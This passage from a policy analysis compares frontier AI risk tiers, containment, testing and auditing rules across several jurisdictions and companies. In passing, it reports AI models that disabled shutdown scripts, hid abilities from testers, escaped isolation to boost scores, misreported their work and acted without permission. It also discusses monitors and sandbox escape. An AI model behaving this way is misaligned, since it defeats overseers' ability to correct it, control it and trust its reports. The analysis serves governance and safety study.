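There is also a gap in what companies have to report. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copied the weights of a Critical model and nobody had yet been hurt, the duty to report would not apply. For containment, that duty starts too late, since the authorities could do most to limit the damage before anyone used the copy.

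The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects and has the same gap. Its wording is slightly stricter, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with California's 15 days. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts, and it must renew the statement every two years.

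The new office that will run the scheme within New York's Department of Financial Services is more important for tiers. It can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It could use this power to make companies explain their thresholds more fully, but it probably couldn't impose its own, because under the statute the developer defines them.

### One framework under three laws

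Suppose a company had revenue of $600 million last year and has one model. The company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Its framework has two levels for biological weapons: Level 1 for a model that helps a novice make a known weapon, and Level 2 for one that helps an expert create a new one. The framework has two similar levels for cyberattacks. The model has reached Level 2 in biology and Level 1 in cyber. At either level, two employees must approve any access to the weights.

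In the EU, the model passed the compute threshold early in its original training, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic risk. If the company has signed the Code, its framework is inadequate despite its clear levels, because it still needs a biological tier above Level 2 and tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company must also forecast when it will reach the next tier in each area and explain why the present risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework.

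Under California law, the model became a frontier model during reinforcement learning, when its total training compute passed 10²⁶ operations. The final total was 1.2 × 10²⁶. The company's two levels are more than the law requires, so it doesn't need another above Level 2. It must still cover the remaining required subjects, such as internal use, and publish the document, though it can redact trade secrets and details that would weaken its security.

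Suppose a company's framework bars engineers from opening the weights alone, and one does so. The company has broken its framework, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million. A competitor that had promised only "appropriate access controls" might have the same lapse without breaking its framework. In the EU, the Commission would assess whether a company's security was adequate as a whole, so the lapse would be evidence against either company.

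From January 2027, the same document would largely meet New York's requirements if it were detailed enough, but the company would also have to file its disclosure statement before operating the model there. If the company's revenue had been $450 million, neither state would require a framework, but the company would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The model, its dangers and the company's position in the EU would all be unchanged.

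### What California and Congress may add

California's government now wants the state to set some of the requirements itself. In September, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in response to reports of people trying to make biological weapons with AI and of AI agents defeating security controls. A state agency and four outside experts then drew up recommendations, which he released on 18 November. They have no legal force until the legislature acts.

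In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California proposes that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for AI developers. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment, building on two laws that Newsom had already signed, SB 813 and AB 1405. Companies would need verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, a subject missing from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

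"Containment" in this proposal mainly means the ability to switch a model off. That helps against an agent that has escaped its sandbox but still runs on the developer's machines, but not once the weights have been stolen. A company could therefore have an excellent shutdown protocol and still be poor at containment in the broader sense, which includes protecting the weights from theft.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes recommendations that would require large developers to show that they can shut their models down. Such a demonstration could test measures like OpenAI's control for stopping a research workload within 35 seconds. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours.

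According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Unlike a capability threshold, this trigger depends on events, so a modest model could meet it during an attack, while a Critical model that operated safely might never meet it.

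The baseline standards could change American containment tiers more than the shutdown power would. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they would refer to national and international standards. SB 53 already requires companies to describe how they incorporate such standards, but lets them choose which ones to use and how closely to follow them. If the state adopted a finished standard for weight security and required it for models with a particular capability, California would have a containment tier fixed by law. The Governor's announcement promises a baseline for everyone but doesn't mention graded levels.

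Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* in late November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed him, has said he will work with them to put incident reporting and shutdown authority into law, so the proposals may well survive if they miss Newsom's deadline.

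Congress has not passed a comparable law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that several bills and drafts were circulating, some with support from both parties, but that there was no consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has opposed measures that might slow the industry. The accord he signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary.

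Lawmakers also haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws and set no requirements of its own, developers would no longer face state penalties for breaking their published frameworks.

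## How China and South Korea grade frontier risk

China has two grading schemes for AI that are easy to confuse, partly because both have had a "Framework 2.0". A state standards committee wrote one to grade the risks of AI applications. The non-profit research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI wrote the other for developers of frontier models, and it is much more similar to the policies of Western laboratories. Neither scheme is law. South Korea has a law, but it sets a single threshold for the most powerful systems, with no tiers above it.

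### China's official grades

The standards committee, TC260, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version introduced a way to grade risks by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

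Two of the three factors describe how people use a system, so a single model can have several grades. If a school uses a model to mark homework and a grid operator uses the same model to balance a province's electricity supply, the second use would presumably get a much higher grade. That grade helps the grid operator decide how closely to supervise the model, but it doesn't help the developer decide how well to guard the weights, because a thief gets the same file in either case. A model still in testing has hardly any scenario or scale to grade, although the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

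TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced the second version in September. It keeps the three factors but gives containment more attention. Its list of risks includes theft of weights through flaws in computing infrastructure. The framework also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their test scores. A new appendix covers AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, reports that the appendix calls for each agent to have its own identity and the fewest permissions possible, for a person to approve high-risk operations, and for operators to revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it.

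TC260's three factors don't include training compute. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) claims that TC260 has a dedicated tier for systems near 10²⁶ operations but cites no supporting passage, so the claim is doubtful.

The frameworks have little legal force of their own. DataGuidance's *China* says the first version is neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the second a technical document that explores grading methods. On 15 July 2026, TC260 released a draft national standard that would set a procedure for assigning the grades. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator would first classify an application by scenario, task and capabilities, then grade it by the likelihood and severity of harm. The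 strictest applicable grade would apply to the whole application, so one major risk would make it major overall.

China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027. That may be a slip for 2026, which would make the consultation exactly 60 days long. Even once final, the standard would probably be a recommended one, but Chinese regulators often use such standards as a benchmark when judging whether a company has complied with binding laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI services. The arrangement resembles the EU's Code of Practice. China Briefing suggests that regulators could later attach filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher grades.

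### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they meant it as an example for developers to adopt. The latest version is 2.0. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, published a companion for models with downloadable weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It takes its lines from version 2.0 and adapts that version's zones.

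A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter safety protocols and stronger assurance. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. These are close to the risks that the EU's Code specifies and to the four areas for which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines risk tiers.

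The lines divide models into three zones.

| Zone | General response | Response if the developer plans to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish in full, with documentation and monitoring through feedback channels |
| Yellow | Require enhanced safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, to vetted researchers only, or through an online service while evaluation of the weight release continues |
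| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

Tse and colleagues list the main yellow-zone measures in version 2.0 as user identity checks, input and output filters, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. These are all deployment safeguards. The zone descriptions don't specify which attackers the developer's security must stop, so two laboratories with yellow-zone models could protect their weights very differently. A yellow rating therefore doesn't correspond to any one of RAND's security levels.

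### Where real models fall

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the lines to real models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven risk areas. Every model it tested was in the green or yellow zone. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research and development, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

If most models are in the yellow zone for persuasion, most need enhanced safeguards and authorisation, and the line does little to single out the unusually dangerous ones. The result for cyber offence is old, dating from July 2025, a little over a year before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

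Version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), reassesses five areas and adds 17 difficult scenarios to the hacking benchmark. Concordia AI also runs a risk monitor. An August 2026 update, listed by Wagner and Lindblad (2026) in *AI Safety in China*, reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. The monitor uses its own indices, so crossing that threshold doesn't necessarily put a model in the red zone.

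### A biological red line beside OpenAI's threshold

One of the biological red lines in the July 2025 version is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the High threshold, which a model reaches if it helps novices more than the tools available in 2021 could. Both describe the danger that a model lets more people obtain a biological weapon.

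The Chinese wording is broader in some respects. It doesn't specify who gets the help or what to compare it with, so even a good search engine lowers barriers if the wording is read literally. It also covers acquiring an existing agent, so a model that helped someone buy or steal a pathogen could cross the red line without reaching High, which requires the person to create the threat.

In practice, the tests have to make the red line more precise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists two of them: WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which tests biological research skills. Both measure the model's knowledge and reasoning, but they don't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory with its help.

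The larger difference is in what happens after a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold and Google's capability levels work like the Chinese scheme's yellow lines, although OpenAI's wording is closer to that of the red line. If a model gave novices real help with a known pathogen, OpenAI would rate it High, add safeguards and perhaps release it. Under the Chinese scheme, the same help could put the model in the red zone and stop its release.

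That conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two schemes could lead to the same decision on release while giving the model quite different labels. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers keep reducing a model's risk until it is acceptable, which implies that good safeguards can move a model to a lower zone. OpenAI rates the model before safeguards, so adding them doesn't change its rating. OpenAI's label is more useful for containment because it describes the model a thief would get.

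Translation also causes problems, mostly in the official documents. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears twice in the Chinese title of *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The English title uses "Cybersecurity" for the first and "Safety Requirements" for the second. So "safety measures" in the English version of a Chinese framework may include protection against theft.

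The names of the grades also vary. SESEC's "moderate" and "considerable" risk seem to be the same levels that China Briefing translates as "general" and "relatively serious". "General risk" is the second-lowest of five levels, though it sounds like a type of risk. The best starting point for comparing these grades with a Western scale is their rank and their Chinese definitions.

### Open weights in a graded scheme

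Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes most yellow-zone measures ineffective. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

They reason that an ordinary user may not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else. Developers should therefore assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights. Safety training offers little protection against such a group. In one case that Tse and colleagues cite, researchers defeated an advanced method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They did so by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the training data works better, because an ability the model never learned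 is harder to restore. But a user can still give the model the missing information through a search tool.

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 shows how a developer can combine open weights with graded controls. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through an online service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release delays the irreversible decision to publish the weights until the developer has better evidence, but it doesn't make the published model any easier to contain.

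Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter measures for releases well below the closed frontier, which could undermine the scheme's lower thresholds. The recommendation makes sense if the aim is to limit the danger each release adds, but the frontier now includes Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cyber attack. An open model could be well behind Astra and still have capabilities that would have caused alarm a year earlier. Tse and colleagues do warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases, and they recommend that developers review their thresholds periodically.

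The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model could therefore be safe to release in a well-prepared country and too dangerous elsewhere. Anyone can download published weights, though, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

The companion leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable because whoever downloads a model decides how to isolate it, and its developer cannot shut down a copy that escapes.

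### How far Chinese developers publish their own frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) identified safety frameworks at five American companies but none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has since helped write the open-weight companion, which is a step forward, but the document makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to holding a particular model at a particular threshold.

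Chinese companies have done more through collective documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the acknowledgements in TC260's second framework include Alibaba and Huawei. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes industry commitments whose signatories agree to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". These texts show what companies regard as good practice, but outsiders can't use them to predict what a company such as DeepSeek would do if its next model crossed a red line.

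### South Korea's single threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. GCSP reports that the Act and its decree identify high-performance systems by a combination of compute, capability and effect on society, with about 10²⁶ training operations as the reference point. California and New York use the same compute figure as their only criterion.

Under Article 32 of the Act, the company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article doesn't specify how well the company must protect the weights or isolate the running model. The same basic duties apply to every system that qualifies, as in the EU's class of models with systemic risk.

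The Act also has a category for "high-impact" AI, which is not a higher tier because it depends on a system's use rather than its capability. It covers ten areas, including energy, health care, nuclear power, hiring and lending. A small model that screens job applicants could be high-impact even if a far more powerful one that writes software is not. OhmyNews reports that companies had asked the ministry only about ten times to confirm whether a system was high-impact, and that the ministry aimed to revise its guidelines by January 2027.

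*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, uses 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Any tier in that assessment describes a country's preparations, so it can't be used to classify a model. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to roll back a model or shut it down.

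## How a tier is checked and enforced

A capability threshold restrains a developer only if somebody tests the model properly, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and can stop the work if they aren't. Frontier developers still do most of this themselves. Outside auditors have begun to check some of it, but mostly against rules the developers wrote.

### From test to signature

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges the results of staff tests and recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the company's 2025 framework, leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, so the committee is the main check on management. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear which decisions must be reviewed.

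In September, Paul Christiano, a technology adviser to the US government, joined the board committee. Christiano said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He also said the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee now includes a critic, but outsiders still can't see the evidence it considers.

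Government testing can be just as opaque. In August, the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models before release. Only a select group of companies will know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). If one of them announces that its model has passed, the public will not know what the model had to do.

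### What makes test results comparable

Testers have to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They can give it better tools, more time, more attempts or extra training for the task. METR found that developers' policies commonly state an intention not to underestimate a model's capabilities, but two companies that sincerely intend this can still get very different scores.

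Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each question on a biology test correctly. A company that allows one attempt per question will report a score of about 20%. Another company that allows ten independent attempts and counts a question as solved if any of them succeeds will report about 89% for the same model. Scores on shorter tests are also less precise. A score of 60% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points on 1,000 questions.

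Companies also alter the tests. To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, an existing benchmark, with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. That probably made it a better test, but its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the original.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard includes a template for developers to fill in, and outsiders can use the standard to score the reports that developers publish with their models.

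| Part of the report | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger that the test relates to, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and a sample question with the model's response |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how graders marked the answers, and how well they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to draw out its ability |
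| Performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people performed on the test, or another point of comparison with an explanation |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

The most useful thing to specify for a tier is the test result that would rule a capability in or out. If a company commits to that result before testing, it can't easily change the threshold after seeing the score. The company must also report which safeguards were active during the test, because a low score from a model that refuses to answer shows little about what a thief could do with its weights.

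Some of these details could help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and publish that party's statement. A similar arrangement could work for containment, where full disclosure would help attackers.

STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is or whether the developer's conclusions are sound. A company could score well by describing an easy, badly chosen test in perfect detail. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. McCaslin and colleagues think extending STREAM to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be fairly simple.

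STREAM also does not set thresholds, so two companies with identical scores can still choose different tiers. Readers could at least see that the companies disagreed about the threshold rather than the evidence.

### Judging the safeguards

Once a model is assigned to a tier, someone has to decide whether its safeguards are adequate. Developers have no agreed way to do this, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations.

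Two of the proposals are about comparing companies. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, report the results for each category of biological risk, and say how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they are bypassed. They would also report false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguards block. Without that figure, a company could get a perfect score by blocking every question about biology, which would make the model useless to biologists.

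Developers would report separately on each major way they offer a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. For example, the contractors who misused an API key in 2026 accessed Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers it normally has. A single assessment of the model's safeguards would not have covered that route.

The GovAI report also recommends that safeguards get stronger as a model becomes more dangerous within a tier. This matters for a tier as wide as OpenAI's High, which includes both a model that has just crossed the threshold and one that is almost Critical. Developers would explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. The last two recommendations would give vetted researchers access to models with fewer restrictions, in return for closer oversight.

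These recommendations are not a complete standard. Current evaluations mostly test safeguards built into or around the model, and tend to leave out access controls and monitoring after release. The report outlines a way to assess all these protections together and combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. This resembles RAND's approach to securing model weights, but the levels have not yet been worked out in detail.

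There is a larger gap for containment. The GovAI recommendations cover misuse of a model through the developer's service, so a company could reach the highest safeguard level while storing its weights on a badly protected server. STREAM doesn't cover weight security either. An evaluator using both could learn a good deal about how dangerous a model is and how well it resists misuse, but almost nothing about how well the developer has contained it.

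### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and examines how it applies to frontier AI.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't reach the internet during a training run. The developer might claim that the sandbox has no outside connection, that the model can't break out of it, and that monitors would stop the run in time if it did. The evidence might be a network scan, several weeks of escape attempts by the same model, and timed drills in which staff shut the run down. A critic could accept the scan but point out that the escape attempts used an earlier checkpoint, which would weaken the second claim and make the case depend more on the third.

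An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a sandbox and a monitor exist, but the safety case also has to explain why they are enough for this model in this setting. For instance, the argument above wouldn't support giving the model to employees with internet access, because it depends on there being no outside connection.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a goal OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

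The September guidelines describe what the documentation should cover. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends cleaning training data so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. It also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the monitors that read it. OpenAI says developers should also record agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and have an alert system that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

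Safety cases suit frontier AI because they don't need a fixed list of controls, which would soon be out of date. They are also easy to abuse, because the developer chooses the claims, collects the evidence and writes the argument. People who want to start a training run are likely to find their own argument convincing, so another organisation must be able to examine the case and reject it. OpenAI's proposal would be much stronger with an outside reviewer than as an internal procedure.

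### Who audits the developer

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI published its guidelines, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control. Technical controls monitor the model during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

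Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord has no rules on the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and companies don't have to publish the results. It also lets the company and auditor agree on how much access the auditor gets to the company's models and records. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't set a common testing method.

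Illinois will require independent audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in the summer of 2026. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that reaches that size later has 90 days before the requirement applies. California and New York also regulate frontier developers but do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

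The developer still picks the auditor, but the law sets requirements for competence and conflicts of interest. It also has rules on the auditor's access, keeping records and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). After several groups, including Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, raised concerns, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include. They also protected proprietary information and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

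The auditor applies a mixture of state and company rules. The Act requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights and ensures that staff follow the framework. The auditor checks compliance with these requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the developer decides what to promise on each subject. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes the audits only as verifying compliance with the developer's own framework.

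California has taken a different approach. Newsom wants to base independent testing on two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 draft of SB 813 let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, and developers could choose among the bodies. Each body would judge models under its own plan, approved by the Attorney General, which would also set out what developers had to disclose to that body. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report auditor misconduct. It set no standard for the models or for access to them. The terms of both bills may have changed before Newsom signed them.

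Unlike the accord and Illinois, the draft of SB 813 would not have left the standard to the developer. But certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, so the certificates would have meant little unless the Attorney General rejected weak plans.

Congress might go further and have the models themselves tested. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes two proposals that OpenAI reportedly supports. The FRONTIER Act would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators. A second bill, which senators were still drafting in September, would let the Secretary of Commerce subject new models to safety tests before release. An evaluator could find that a model is more dangerous than the company believes, which an auditor might miss because reviewing the company's controls may not involve running the model.

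### Certifying a company's own rules

If every developer writes its own standard, an audit may certify only that the developer follows its own rules. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, makes a related criticism of the White House accord. Two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments "with vastly different levels of rigor" (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*), and customers and regulators wouldn't know how much confidence to place in either.

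When an audit checks only whether a company kept its own promises, the company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Suppose one company promises that an outside team will spend three months each year trying to steal its model weights, and another promises to review its list of authorised employees once a year. Both pass if they keep their promises. If the first company's team has to stop after two months, that company fails, although its weights are probably still safer than the other company's.

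Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. She also warns that a firm that helped design the controls shouldn't be trusted to judge them without scrutiny. Her firm sells such audits, so it would benefit from these rules, but that doesn't make them wrong. The rules would make auditors more reliable, but they wouldn't determine how strong the controls have to be.

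One reply is that detailed standards would do more harm than good at this stage. National Law Review argues that companies know things about their systems that regulators may not, and that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a list of technical requirements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the accord's audits and reviews should give people more confidence that models will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

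Auditing a company against its own rules is worthwhile because companies often fail to do what they think they are doing. Anthropic believed that its evaluation environments were closed, and it took about three months to discover that one was open to the internet. An auditor could have found this by comparing the environment with Anthropic's own description of it, without needing a common standard. But such audits can't show that the rules are strict enough or that two companies are equally safe.

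The industry may write a common standard itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI has argued that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could let them set the rules for everyone else and protect their lead, according to InfoCom. Cohere competes with those laboratories, but his concern is reasonable, because a standard that only the largest laboratories could afford to meet would exclude smaller rivals even if it made models safer.

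### When the safeguards fall short

A laboratory can drop the consequence it promised for a failed check before that consequence is needed. In the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

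Anthropic's worry about falling behind is reasonable, but every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The change also makes the rule harder for outsiders to apply. Under the old rule, they could work out what Anthropic had promised to do from the test results and the state of the safeguards, but now they also need to know how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is.

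In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, though its published thresholds didn't require it to. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. She said it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

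Both problems are alignment failures, which OpenAI's capability thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement don't measure, so neither would move a model from High to Critical. A company that relied on its tiers alone could have released the model with the same safeguards as its predecessor.

The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model that customers wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base, so it gave up a release but kept the underlying work. It has made larger sacrifices elsewhere. Its extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold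 over cyber risks* (2026), and its stricter security requirements have delayed research.

Anthropic has also slowed down since it dropped its pledge. InfoCom reported in December that the company had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. Both companies have therefore held back work voluntarily, and either could decide differently next time.

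According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can change that framework under the same 30-day publication rule as in California. A company that had promised to pause could therefore avoid a penalty by removing the promise before training, and would only have to explain the change publicly.

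## Whether the schemes can be translated into one another

These schemes use mostly compatible terms, but most of their levels don't correspond. Someone who knows OpenAI's and Google's vocabularies can restate one of OpenAI's rules in Google's words. It is much harder to say which Google level matches OpenAI's High, because the companies measure different things and sometimes disagree about the risk itself. A crosswalk, a table that matches one scheme's levels to another's, can clear up differences in wording, but people would still have to run the missing tests and agree on how much danger is acceptable.

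METR compared twelve company policies and found that all of them have deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine have conditions for halting a release, and nine cover the timing of tests. Only seven express an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Agreement on this last element is the weakest, but it matters most for translating between the schemes because translation depends on comparable test results.

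METR counts any commitment, even a very thin one. It includes xAI among the eleven companies that cover weight security and quotes the company's claim of protection against "a motivated non-state actor". Stelling and colleagues, who scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, gave xAI 0% for containment measures because it doesn't explain what its protections are. Both results are correct, but only the score shows that xAI has described no measures that could be translated into another scheme.

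### Which differences are only wording

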